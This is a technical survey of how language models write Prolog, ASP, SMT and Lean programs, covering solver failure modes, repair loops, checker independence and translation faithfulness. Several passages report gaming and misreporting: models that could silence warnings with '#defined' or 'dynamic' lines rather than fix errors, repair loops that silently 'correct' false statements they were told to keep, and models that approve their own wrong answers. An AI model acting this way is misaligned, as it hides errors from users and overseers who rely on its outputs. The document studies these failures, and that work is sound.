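Ishay and Lee attribute SMT's lead on these puzzles to the models' greater exposure to Z3 code, but most of the lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 88% of the larger puzzles with SMT and 25% with ASP. Without Flash, the averages are 68.3% for SMT and 64.0% for ASP, and ASP leads on the ZebraLogic puzzles, 84.5% to 80.8%. Flash's ASP errors were mostly misused operators and faulty pooling, and the short guide raised its ASP score on the larger puzzles to 70.3%. Unfamiliarity with ASP is therefore a good explanation for Flash's results but a weaker one for the other models'.

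Which language works better depends on the problem, so a system could choose the language case by case. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025), the model picks first-order logic, logic programming or propositional satisfiability before translating the problem.

### A benchmark with its own negation

Some texts need a semantics that no standard solver provides. Mensfelt and colleagues tested PrologMCP, their Prolog server, on PARARULE-Plus, a large set of artificial deduction problems about people and animals. The word "not" has two meanings in this dataset. In a rule, "not dull" means the initial facts don't include dullness, even if other rules make the person dull. In a question, "not dull" means dullness is neither stated nor derivable.

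Suppose Charlie is strong, strong people are dull, and anyone who is not dull is kind. In ordinary Prolog, Charlie is dull and therefore not shown to be kind. By the benchmark's definition Charlie is dull and also kind, because no initial fact says that he is dull. A Prolog program can reproduce this if it keeps a separate record of the initial facts:

```
strong(charlie).
initially(strong, charlie).
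:- dynamic initially/2.
dull(X) :- strong(X).
kind(X) :- \+ initially(dull, X).
```

As a precaution, the `dynamic` line makes Prolog treat a missing record as a failed search instead of an error. Prolog derives from the last rule that Charlie is kind, because the record of initial facts has no entry for dullness.

Mensfelt and colleagues first sampled 400 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each translated them into Prolog, and both got every one right. Of the reasoning models that worked in plain English, Sonnet with extended thinking also got them all right and o4-mini missed one. Ordinary Prolog negation would have given a different answer in only 6 of the 400 problems and sent Prolog into an endless loop in another 15. The team then collected 200 problems of these two kinds.

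| System, on the 200 selected problems | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 1.00 | 6.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 0.94 | 11.9 |

The prompt gave the translating models the encoding itself, which was to record every initial fact a second time under `initially` and use that record for every negation in a rule. It also included a right and a wrong version of a sample rule. The reasoning models received the benchmark's definition too, in words and with examples, but they had to keep to it through each derivation. In one problem from the first sample, o4-mini reverted to the usual meaning of "not" and got the answer wrong. Prolog can't make this mistake once the program contains the right condition. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would notice an unusual negation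 and devise an encoding for it.

The correct answer to all 200 selected problems is "false", so a system that always answered "false" would have scored perfectly. A five-point gap is therefore modest evidence for the solver.

### Searches that never end

The loops that Mensfelt and colleagues found are a general weakness of Prolog's backward search. *Tabling with Delimited Control* gives a small example, here with longer names, in which a path is a chain of edges:

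```
path(X,Y) :- path(X,Z), edge(Z,Y).
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
edge(1,2). edge(2,3).
```

The logic is right, but Prolog never finishes any query about paths. To answer `path(1,Y)`, it tries the top rule, whose first condition is `path(1,Z)`. That is the same query with a different variable, so Prolog tries the top rule again and repeats this until it runs out of memory. Programmers call this left recursion because the predicate's call to itself is leftmost in the rule's body.

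Moving the call to the end and putting the simpler rule on top solves the problem for these edges:

```
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Z), path(Z,Y).
```

Adding `edge(2,1).` creates a cycle in the graph, and Prolog can loop forever again. When asked for a path from 1 to 4, which does not exist, it keeps going back and forth between 1 and 2 instead of answering no.

Prolog systems offer a remedy called tabling, which stores the answers to a query and suspends any repetition of that query. According to the SWI-Prolog manual, the stored answers take up memory and do not update automatically when the facts change. An agent that edits its program between queries may therefore read an outdated answer unless it allows for this.

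Clingo handles both versions of the path program. It starts from the edges and adds paths until nothing new appears, so the order of rules and conditions doesn't matter. Datalog queries always terminate, as Rader and Russo note, because the language leaves out the functions that could build new terms without limit. Clingo allows arithmetic, so its programs may not terminate. For example, `n(0). n(X+1) :- n(X).` has infinitely many consequences, and clingo never finishes listing them.

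An unfinished search must not count as a "no", because negation as failure applies only once the search for a proof has ended. PrologMCP therefore limits the depth and duration of each query and reports when a query reaches either limit.

A finite search can also take far too long. A puzzle with six houses and six categories has (6!)⁶ arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Clingo can handle such a search because it records which combinations of choices led to contradictions and avoids repeating them. Plain Prolog backtracks without recording them.

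In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for ZebraLogic puzzles after seeing one worked example. It solved 96.8% of the easy puzzles with Prolog and 96.4% with a Python constraint library. On hard puzzles, it solved 44.0% with Prolog and 62.1% with the Python library. Prolog's slower search may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o's command of the language may also matter, since without an example it made considerably more syntax errors in Prolog than in Python.

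### Programs that grow too large

ASP solvers avoid Prolog's loops at a price, because clingo has to ground the program, replacing variables with constants, before it can search. A rule with k variables and n constants has up to nᵏ instances. Consider a rule for pairs of places that are two links apart:

```
two_apart(X,Z) :- link(X,Y), link(Y,Z).
```

With 1,000 places, its three variables give 1,000³, or a billion, instances. Doubling the number of places multiplies that by eight.

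Good grounders rarely write out every possible rule instance. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) explains that the grounder inside clingo simplifies as it goes and leaves out irrelevant instances without changing the answer sets. If each place has two outgoing links, the rule above needs only 4,000 instances. In an example from *Towards Datalog on Quantum Annealers* (2026), full grounding of a path program with four constants and three edges would produce 83 rule instances, and pruning leaves 18.

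Pruning depends on the grounder knowing which conditions can never be true. Suppose the links are what the solver has to choose:

```
{ link(X,Y) } :- place(X), place(Y).
```

Now any of the million possible links might exist, so the grounder cannot discard any instances and must again produce all billion. Beiser, Woltran and Hecher (2025), in *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics*, call this the grounding bottleneck and consider it a main reason why industry has been slow to adopt ASP. They use a technique that grounds each condition of a rule separately, so the size of the ground program depends on the number of arguments in a predicate rather than the number of variables in a rule. This gives the solver more work and can slow the search, so their system estimates for each rule whether the technique will help.

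Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Diminution*, give the example of a household robot whose ASP planner would usually fail with a few hundred objects because grounding takes too long. Their method grounds the program over a selected subset of the constants, which cut grounding time by up to 70% on average. The subset must be chosen carefully, because leaving out a constant can change the answers. In a map-colouring program with three colours, dropping one node let the solver use all three colours on its neighbours, leaving no colour for the missing node.

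The language model's choice of predicates affects the size of the grounding. For the puzzle with six houses and six categories, a single predicate linking a house to all its attributes would take seven arguments and have 6⁷, or 279,936, possible instances. Six predicates that each link a house to one attribute would have 216 in total. For this reason, Ishay and Lee warn models in their prompt against using predicates with many arguments.

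Clingo seldom ran out of time in these experiments. With a guide and after revisions, the four reasoning models were left with 258 wrong programs on the grid and Sudoku puzzles, and only 9 of these exceeded the 80-second limit. However, the puzzles are small, and planning for a warehouse or a household would require far more grounding.

### Contradictions and programs without a solution

Some programs finish running but give useless results. Suppose a text states in one place that Ben is suspended and in another that he is not, and the model translates both statements faithfully into classical logic. No situation satisfies both, so Z3 returns "unsat" no matter what else one adds.

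When the premises contradict each other, the usual test for a conclusion is no longer useful. Adding the negation of "Ana may enter" gives "unsat", so one concludes that she may enter. Adding the negation of "Ana may not enter" instead also gives "unsat", so one concludes that she may not. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, including statements about people the contradiction doesn't mention. The solver's guarantee still holds, since all these conclusions do follow from the premises. A simple precaution is to check the premises alone for consistency before testing any conclusion.

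Prolog would not detect the same contradiction. A Prolog fact cannot state that Ben is not suspended, so the model would either leave that statement out or invent an unrelated predicate such as `not_suspended(ben)`. In the second case, Prolog would confirm both that Ben is suspended and that he is not, without reporting a conflict.

In ASP, `suspended(ben)` and `-suspended(ben)` cannot be in the same stable model, so a program with both facts has no stable model. Skeptical inference is then meaningless, because every statement is trivially true in all stable models when there are none. Xiu and Liu discarded such problems when they built their benchmark. The single rule `open :- not open.` can have the same effect. It makes a door open if it isn't open, so a program with this rule has no stable model unless something else makes `open` true.

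For all such programs clingo prints UNSATISFIABLE and no answer set. Take the program that gives out lab keys, and add the requirement that Ben must have one:

```
:- not holds_key(ben).
```

This conflicts with the constraint that only people who may enter can hold a key, and with the fact that Ben is suspended. Clingo's output includes none of the three. The cause is easy to find in a four-line program, but a puzzle with 25 clues has at least 25 constraints, any of which could be wrong.

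A wrong answer set is more informative than none, since the model can compare it with the puzzle and find, for instance, two occupations in one house. Ishay and Lee found that 104 of the 258 wrong programs written with a guide had no answer set. Without a guide, 231 of 345 had none, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of them. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, 61 of that model's 62 failures were programs with no answer set that up to ten rounds of revision had not fixed. Some solvers can extract an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the program that is contradictory by itself. Ishay and Lee suggest this as an improvement, but their system did not include it.

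## Repairing a program from solver feedback

The first draft of a logic program is often wrong in ways that appear as soon as a solver runs it. A repair loop gives the language model a chance to correct the program before anyone relies on the result. The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes a program.
2. The solver runs the program under a time limit.
3. The model receives the text, its program and the solver's output.
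4. The model either accepts the result, which ends the loop, or revises the program, which sends the loop back to step 2.
5. If the number of revisions reaches a fixed limit first, the loop ends without an accepted result.

Systems differ most in how they decide to accept a program. The agent that Mensfelt and colleagues tested with PrologMCP, their Prolog server, has five attempts and stops at the first program that loads and runs without an error. In Ishay and Lee's system, the model decides after every run. It replies either UPDATE, with a complete new program, or PASS, which its instructions permit only when it is "absolutely sure". The first kind of loop never revises a program that runs but gives a wrong answer, while Ishay and Lee's can do so only if the model notices the mistake.

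### What a model can learn from the output

PrologMCP offers nine tools, several of which help an agent find faults. The simplest case is a syntax error. `consult_text`, which loads a program, returns each message with its type and, where possible, the line and column. It still loads the facts and rules it can read, so the agent can correct one predicate with `replace_predicate` and keep the rest. If the correction doesn't compile, the session stays as it was.

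An undefined predicate often means that the model used two names for one thing, as in the lab program that mixes `suspended` and `is_suspended`. SWI-Prolog stops with an `existence_error` because no fact or rule defines `is_suspended`. The agent can look up the name with `inspect_predicate`, which suggests existing predicates with similar names. Clingo only prints a notice that the predicate appears in no rule head, then continues and concludes that Ben may enter.

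Prolog's error for an undefined predicate is easy to suppress by accident. Mensfelt and colleagues' prompt instructs the model to declare as `dynamic` any predicate that appears only under negation and has no facts or rules. This is right for a predicate such as `suspended` when the text never describes anyone as suspended, but it would also suppress the error when the model has given the same predicate two different names.

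When clingo finds no answer set, the model can look for the conflicting rules by deleting rules one at a time and rerunning the solver. If the lab's key program also requires Ben to have a key, deleting any one of the three conflicting lines restores a solution. This narrows the search to those lines, but the model has to consult the text to determine which one is wrong.

The model can compare a concrete answer set with the problem text. That is probably how it noticed the doubled occupations in Ishay and Lee's six-house puzzle, although the answer satisfied all 25 clues as the program encoded them. Ishay and Lee make such comparisons easier by prompting the model to write programs that display intermediate facts as well as the final answer.

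However, clingo stopped after one answer set in that run, and its line "Models : 1+" means there may be others. If the program was missing a clue, the answer shown could have been correct by luck. Asking for a second answer set would usually expose the omission, because a puzzle of this kind has only one solution.

A proof trace shows how the solver reached a conclusion. PrologMCP's `trace_goal` returns the proof as a tree. For the faulty lab rule `may_enter(X) :- staff(X).`, the proof that Ben may enter would amount to this:

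```
may_enter(ben)
    staff(ben)
```

The tree contains nothing about suspension, so an agent that compares it with the policy has a good chance of finding the missing exception. Whether agents use such traces well is an open question. In Mensfelt and colleagues' experiments, the models translated every problem successfully on the first attempt, so the repair tools were hardly used.

### What revision fixed and what it left

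Ishay and Lee tested each model on 1,000 problems with the short guide to ASP, comparing the accuracy of its first program with its accuracy after revision. Average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 78.0%. The last column of the table gives the false-accept rate, the share of approved results that were wrong.

| Model | First program | After revision | Revisions per problem | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
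| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 0.9 | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 2.0 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 2.2 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 5.4 | 37.3% |

DeepSeek V3, the only non-reasoning model, had the most to correct and made the most revisions, but it gained only 13.5 points. o4-mini started only slightly higher and gained 45.7.

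Most of the improvement came from syntax. On the grid and Sudoku puzzles, the wrong programs of the four reasoning models had these faults:

| Fault | First program | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Time limit exceeded | 17 | 9 |
| No answer set | 116 | 104 |
| Wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |
| Total | 610 | 258 |

The number of programs with a wrong answer set went up slightly. Ishay and Lee attribute this to programs that had both a syntax error and a logical error, since the logical error appears only after the model has fixed the syntax.

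For the same reason, the table understates how many logical errors the loop corrected. The four models wrote 1,200 first programs, of which 823 ran to the end, and 233 of those (28%) had logical errors, giving no answer set or a wrong one. If the 342 programs that later compiled had contained logical errors at the same rate, about 330 programs would have had them. After revision, 231 did. So the loop may have corrected about 30% of logical errors, compared with 95% of syntax errors. This estimate is rough, since harder puzzles probably produce more errors of both kinds.

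Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, give a formal account of the difference. Let *e* be the solver's output for a program and *z* the feedback that the solver provides for repair:

```
z = the error message,   if e reports a failure
z = nothing,             if the program ran
```

They call the second case the silent region. A solver checks a program against the rules of the programming language, and leaving out a clue breaks none of them. Ishay and Lee's loop gives the model the answer set in this case, but the model has to judge whether the answer fits the text. A model that misread a clue when writing the program may misread it again when checking the answer.

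Error messages don't guarantee a repair. In *SemOPT* (2026), a system that writes programs for optimisation problems, between 33% and 47% of the programs had execution errors. Regenerating the code from the solver's messages repaired 64% to 82% of those, depending on the benchmark. SemOPT corrects errors in meaning in a separate step, applied only to code that already runs.

Some syntax errors can be fixed without a language model. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) describes a system that first applies fixed rewriting rules to common mistakes in Datalog programs. The system returns the parser's errors to the model only when those rules are not enough.

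### False accepts and needless revisions

The false-accept rates depend on how well each model writes programs as well as how well it checks them, so they don't establish Ishay and Lee's conclusion that stronger models check more reliably. A model that wrote only correct programs would have no false accepts even if it approved every program without checking it. A cleaner test would give every model the same set of correct and incorrect programs to judge.

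The rate also covers only approved results. DeepSeek V3 approved 667 of its 1,000, and 249 of those were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 989, of which 50 were wrong. Gemini's users therefore get wrong answers less often, but the model has approved almost all of the wrong answers they do get.

Revision can also break a correct program. On the credulous questions in MultiLogicNMR, the first programs averaged 87.4% accuracy without a guide. After revision the average fell to 84.3%, and o4-mini's score fell from 89.5% to 82.0%.

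Vaccarino and colleagues measured this damage in four models on five benchmarks covering logic, constraint solving and planning. When a program ran without errors, the model that had written it reviewed it for mistakes and then rewrote it. This process broke 11.8% of the programs that had been correct, and it broke more programs than it fixed.

DRAGO uses ordinary code to look for faults and the model only to repair them. Some checks need no solver, such as whether every predicate has the right number of arguments. Others run the solver again, for example to find conflicting requirements by deleting some of them. A third group compares the program with simple features of the text, such as the number of objects mentioned.

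DRAGO requests a revision only if a check finds a fault. It keeps the new version only if it runs and the checks measure strictly less error than before. Because the measured error must fall with each accepted revision, the loop cannot alternate between two versions.

With DRAGO, the share of correct programs that the repair loop broke fell to 1.3%. Accuracy was 12.9 points higher than with a single attempt and 8.7 points higher than with the model's own reviews. DRAGO still misses any mistake that its checks don't cover, and it needs separate checks for each language. Vaccarino and colleagues wrote them for an SMT language, a constraint language and a planning language, but not for Prolog or ASP.

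### Testing on a smaller problem

Szeider's agent, which solved every problem in ASP-Bench, uses the solver for more than finding errors. Szeider sorted the agent's code executions on the hard problems by purpose and found that less than 10% were for correcting errors, even on the hardest problems. As the problems got harder, the agent used a larger share of its executions to test individual rules before it tried to solve the whole problem. It had to devise these tests itself because it had no access to the benchmark's checking scripts.

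One problem is a variant of the Tower of Hanoi with four disks and four pegs, in which every disk must visit both middle pegs on its way to the last peg. The shortest solution has 19 moves. In its fastest run, the agent wrote a correct program on the first attempt and finished after 6 executions and 101 seconds.

In the slowest run, the solver couldn't solve the agent's first programs in a reasonable time. The agent then cut the puzzle to one to three disks, which the solver handled in under 0.2 seconds. This confirmed that the rules were right and that the problem was the size of the search. The agent tightened the program, went back to four disks and found a 19-move solution after 20 executions and 574 seconds. This run used about five times as many tokens as the fast one.

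Szeider also compared two sets of tools on ten of the hardest problems, running each problem three times with each set. One set let the model run any Python code, including code that builds and solves ASP programs. The other let it add, replace and delete individual rules, much as PrologMCP does. The model succeeded in all 30 runs with the Python tools, averaging 16 tool calls, and in 27 of 30 with the rule-editing tools, averaging 47. With Python, the model can generate repetitive constraints in a loop and write its own code to check a solution.

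### One agent to write and another to check

Szeider adapted this agent from CP-Agent, an earlier agent for constraint problems that writes and debugs its own programs. *ALM–ASP* (Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents, a Modeler and a Validator. The Modeler can add, replace and remove rules, view the program and run clingo. The Validator can view and run the program but cannot edit it.

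The Modeler keeps a record of everything it has done. The Validator starts each check with only its instructions, the original text and the current program, so the Modeler's reasoning cannot influence it. The loop ends when the Validator accepts the program or after five rounds.

Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues illustrate the process with a small graph-colouring problem, in which every node needs a colour and connected nodes need different ones. With the names changed, the Modeler's first program might be this:

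```
node(a; b; c).
link(a,b). link(b,c).
{ has(N,C) : colour(C) } <= 1 :- node(N).
:- has(M,C), has(N,C), link(M,N).
```

The program contains two mistakes. One is that no fact or rule defines `colour`, the predicate for the available colours. Clingo reports this, and the Modeler adds `colour(red; green).` Clingo then returns an answer set, and the Modeler stops.

The solver could detect the first mistake by itself, but not the second, which the Validator finds by comparing the program with the text. The choice rule gives each node at most one colour, so a node may have none. The program has 17 answer sets, and in 15 of them at least one node has no colour. The Validator describes the fault, and the Modeler changes `<= 1` to `= 1`, which leaves the two correct colourings, red-green-red and green-red-green.

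Both agents ran on GPT-5 in the main experiments. The first test used the ten problems from the CP-Bench benchmark on which CP-Agent had needed the most tool calls when it wrote Python programs. When both systems wrote ASP, ALM–ASP solved all ten problems and CP-Agent solved nine. The Validator made a difference only on the problem that CP-Agent failed, where it found a fault in the first program and the Modeler corrected it. On the other nine, it accepted the first program it saw.

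The second test used three years of the LP/CP Programming Contest, in which teams of people write logic and constraint programs. Scores are the number of test cases solved:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALM–ASP | 20/50 | 40/50 | 10/25 |
| CP-Agent | 10/50 | 38/50 | 15/25 |
| GPT-5, one attempt without a solver | 10/50 | 30/50 | 5/25 |
| Winning human team | 50/50 (Picat) | 50/50 (Bule) | 10/25 (SpaghettiLP) |
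| Time limit for human teams | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours |

The agents did well against human teams only when the teams had little time. In 2023, CP-Agent beat every team and ALM–ASP tied with the winning team, but in the two earlier years the winning teams solved every problem.

A single attempt by GPT-5 fully solved 5 of the 15 problems, while CP-Agent solved 7 and ALM–ASP solved 8. The one-problem difference between the agents is too small to show that a separate checker helps. The agents also have different tools and instructions, so even a larger gap would not isolate the checker's effect.

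ALM–ASP usually used fewer tokens than CP-Agent but took longer. On one 2023 problem, it used 77,300 tokens and took 1,063 seconds, while CP-Agent used 408,300 tokens and took 712 seconds. On the problem that needed a correction from the Validator, ALM–ASP used 603,300 tokens and took 52 minutes. One 2021 problem remained unsolved after a long series of revisions that used about 877,000 tokens. Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues say that a person still needs to verify the finished programs.

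### Is a checker on the same model independent?

ALM–ASP's Validator has no record of how the Modeler arrived at a program, but both agents run on GPT-5. If GPT-5 tends to misread a certain kind of sentence, both may misread it in the same way.

There is evidence of this problem in other fields. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, including their own. The judges saw each answer in a fresh session and were not told which model had produced it. A model was more likely to accept its own wrong answer than another model's, even after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

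Asking the same checker several times helps catch wrong programs that it accepts on some attempts and rejects on others, but not those it accepts every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows mathematically that reliability levels off below 100% when the checker always accepts some wrong programs. The paper recommends a checker from a different model family, or one that relies on a different source of evidence.

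*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested whether changing the reviewing model helps, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Claude did not review them significantly better in a fresh session than in the session where it wrote them. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%.

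That result could be due to the difference between the models or just to the second model's ability. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, and a weaker reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

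None of these experiments used logic programs, so we don't know how much a different model would improve ALM–ASP's Validator. The solver provides more independent evidence because it doesn't share the model's tendencies in interpreting text, but it can check only what someone has expressed in its language.

### Solver feedback in training

Feedback about meaning is easier to give when someone knows the right answer. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), a model writes rules for answering questions about images. If the rules run but give a wrong answer, the next prompt includes both that answer and the correct one. A user with a new question can't supply the correct answer, but a developer can use solved problems to train a model before anyone uses it.

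*A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (Schrader, Lange et al., 2026) uses solver feedback on ASP programs for grid puzzles. Adding a constraint to an ASP program can remove answer sets but never create new ones, so if a partial program is correct so far, the puzzle's solution must still be among its answer sets.

Schrader and colleagues took 50 puzzles with known solutions and had a model write each program in stages, first the categories and the choice rule, then one clue at a time. At each stage the model wrote five versions, and clingo ran them all. The researchers kept a version as a good example if the correct solution was still among the answer sets. They rejected it if the solution was gone or if clingo reported an error or warning. They then fine-tuned the models on the good examples. They acknowledge that some of these examples may be flawed.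 For instance, a constraint that is too weak passes the test because it never removes the correct solution.

When the trained model works on a new puzzle, the solution is unknown, so a different test has to choose among the versions. Each partial program gets a score based on M, the number of its answer sets:

```
score = 1/M - (error or warning) - (no answer set) - (too many answer sets)
```

Each bracket counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. For the choice rule, the system instead checks that the number of answer sets is correct, which is 36 in the furniture puzzle. After each clue, the system keeps the version with the highest score. If every version scores below zero, it generates more or goes back to an earlier clue.

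The score favours strict constraints, even incorrect ones. The clue that Bonita's item costs $325 should cut the 36 arrangements to 12, for a score of 1/12. A faulty constraint that also required the item to be ash would leave 4 arrangements and score 1/4, so the system would rank it above the correct one. The mistake might show up only when a later clue left no answer set.

The method still worked much better than the models' unaided first attempts. These results are for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, with two worked examples in the prompt. LogicPuzzles has the same format as the training puzzles, and GridPuzzles includes larger ones.

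| Model and test set | Before training | After training | With search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, LogicPuzzles | 31.1% | 55.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 70B, GridPuzzles | 8.0% | 16.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama 8B, LogicPuzzles | 0.0% | 21.6% | 46.8% |

Search also helped a model without the extra training. A simpler version, which chose the best of five candidates without backtracking, raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on LogicPuzzles from 39.2% to 55.4%. Training also improved results with a different prompt. With the step-by-step pipeline that Ishay, Yang and Lee designed for these puzzles in 2023, the 70B model scored 78.4% after training, up from 56.8%.

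The search works because each puzzle has exactly one solution, so fewer answer sets generally mean progress. Many practical problems don't. The lab's key program correctly has two answer sets, and a version that allowed only one would score higher but misstate the policy.

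## Programs that run but misstate the problem

Solvers catch mistakes in their own notation, so the mistakes that reach a user are mostly in programs that run. Here is the lab program again with one name changed:

```
staff(ana).
staff(ben).
on_suspension(ben).
may_enter(X) :- staff(X), not suspended(X).
```

Neither clingo nor SWI-Prolog connects `on_suspension` with `suspended`, so Ben may enter.

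As long as nothing defines `suspended`, the solvers still give a hint, a notice from clingo or an error from SWI-Prolog. But suppose a later paragraph of the policy mentions that Cara, a contractor, is suspended, and the model uses the other name for her:

```
suspended(cara).
```

Now `suspended` has a definition, so both messages disappear. Ben still gets in, and the error is completely silent.

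Clingo's `#defined` directive, which Potassco's *reify-defined.lp* uses to avoid warnings, can hide the notice even without Cara, just as a `dynamic` declaration hides the Prolog error. To remove a warning, a model could add one of these lines instead of correcting the name.

A short script could list every predicate that appears in a fact but in no rule or query. It would find `on_suspension` here, but not if another rule, perhaps about pay, also used that predicate. It would also raise false alarms about facts that the text mentions only in passing.

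### How a translation changes the meaning

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) sorts unfaithful translations into three kinds. It covers steps of mathematical reasoning that AI systems translate into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but the three kinds also apply to logic programs.

- **Error induction** turns a valid statement into a false one. Under the lab's policy Ben may not enter, and the program above makes that false.
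- **Silent correction** turns an invalid statement into a true one. If someone argues that Ben may enter because he is staff, the argument ignores his suspension, yet the program above confirms its conclusion. The usual cause is a model that mends a mistake in the text while translating it.
- **Semantic drift** covers translations that come out true or false as they should but have the wrong content. The one-line program `may_enter(ana).` lets Ana in and keeps Ben out, and it contains nothing of the policy. It would give a wrong answer as soon as the lab suspended Ana.

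To measure the first two kinds, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and GPT-5.2 rewrote each step to make it subtly false. Three language models judged that 97.8% of the rewrites had worked, and people who checked a smaller number mostly agreed. Eight AI systems translated both versions of every step into Lean, and a separate theorem-proving model tried to prove each translation and its negation. A translation had induced an error if the model proved the negation of a correct step, and had silently corrected an error if the model proved a falsified step.

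The test needs no reference translations, and a fault it finds is almost certainly real. It misses semantic drift altogether, along with any fault in a statement that the prover fails to prove or disprove, so the measured fault rates are lower bounds.

Four of the eight systems were small models trained specifically to translate into Lean, and all four often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also corrected the most errors on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards these models for producing statements that can be proved. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less. This may be partly because their prompt included the instruction "Do NOT correct the user's mathematical statements" and two examples of false statements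 translated as written.

The general-purpose models still made such mistakes. One falsified step gave the length of a line segment as 12 units instead of 13, and GPT-5.2 translated it as 12 = 12. Another gave a customer's change as the amount paid plus the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 made that equation an assumption of the theorem, so the conclusion followed directly from it.

Kimina, a specialised model, made a subtler error on a problem about a real number x with 3ˣ = 5. The falsified step gave 3ˣ⁺² as 51 instead of 45. Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The premises therefore contradict each other, and Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

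### Repairs that alter the text

A repair loop can lead a model to silently correct mistakes it was told to preserve. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks students' proofs in a university linear algebra course. The tool splits a proof into steps, translates each one into Lean, tries to verify it, and shows the student the result in English. A repair loop revises the translations that Lean rejects.

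Experts reviewed every step from 23 study sessions. The system had unfaithfully translated 18 of the 1,038 mathematically correct steps and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones, so the rate was about eleven times as high for incorrect steps.

Guo and colleagues trace 12 of the cases to the repair loop. In a typical case, the student had left out a transpose, so the dimensions of two multiplied matrices no longer matched. Lean does not accept such a product, so the statement could compile only if the loop fixed the student's mistake. The loop did this even though the prompt told the model to keep the student's meaning when it was wrong. In most of the remaining cases, the student's step was vague or trivial and the translation made a stronger claim.

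There are only twelve such cases, but they make up about a tenth of the incorrect steps, which are the ones a checking tool is meant to find. Prolog and clingo have no comparable type checks, so they would accept many statements that Lean rejects, but they could still create a similar pressure to misstate the problem. If a text contradicts itself, a faithful ASP program has no answer set, and a model that treats this as its own error may drop constraints until the program has one.

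The tool displayed its interpretation of each step in English, and when the experts judged an interpretation unfaithful, the student agreed 83% of the time. The students had just written the steps, so they knew what they meant. A user asking about a long contract written by someone else would be less able to spot such errors.

### Why no check is complete

A solver can compare a formula only with another formula. Checking a formula against an English sentence therefore requires translating the sentence first, which is the step whose correctness is in question. An English sentence may also have several reasonable readings, in which case it has no single correct translation.

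Every practical check compares the program with a substitute for the problem text, such as the number of answers a question should have, a second translation, an expected result or a property the program should satisfy. Someone has to derive the substitute from the text or from knowledge about the task, and a check can't detect a misreading that affects the program and the substitute in the same way.

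### Exactly one answer

Multiple-choice questions come with a useful piece of knowledge, that only one option is right. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, use it as a filter. For each question from the American law school admission test, their system does the following:

1. The model drafts a plan in English, which lists the people and things in the puzzle, their possible values, and how each clue becomes a constraint. Random sampling makes the plans differ.
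2. The model writes a Z3 program from the plan, with up to two rounds of repair if the program fails to run.
3. Z3 tests every answer option. For a question about what must be true, an option holds if the clues imply it. For a question about what could be true, it holds if it is consistent with the clues.
4. The system keeps the program only if exactly one option holds.
5. After 20 such attempts, the remaining programs vote.

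The filter in step 4 keeps a program only if exactly one answer option holds under it. A program that omits a clue tends to fail this test. On a "could be true" question, the missing clue leaves several options possible, and on a "must be true" question, it may mean that no option follows. A clue encoded with the opposite meaning can rule out every option.

With GPT-4, 20 attempts per question gave 45.1% accuracy without the filter and 78.4% with it. Ni and colleagues also compared the system with plain majority voting, the method that LINC used in 2023. These are the results with GPT-4o:

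| Programs per question | Majority vote only | Draft-and-Prune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 44.1% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 44.7% | 72.2% |
| 20 | 44.6% | 78.0% |

Only 39% of GPT-4o's individual programs led to the right answer. The system still reached 78% accuracy because the filter removed many of the wrong programs before the vote. When sampling was turned off, which removed random variation from the plans, accuracy with 20 programs was 60.2% because repeated attempts were more likely to contain the same mistake.

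Making more programs run didn't reliably improve accuracy. In a test with one program per question and no filter, three rounds of repair raised the share of programs that ran from 87.8% to 97.8%, but accuracy only went from 36.1% to 36.5%. With two rounds, accuracy was 45.7%.

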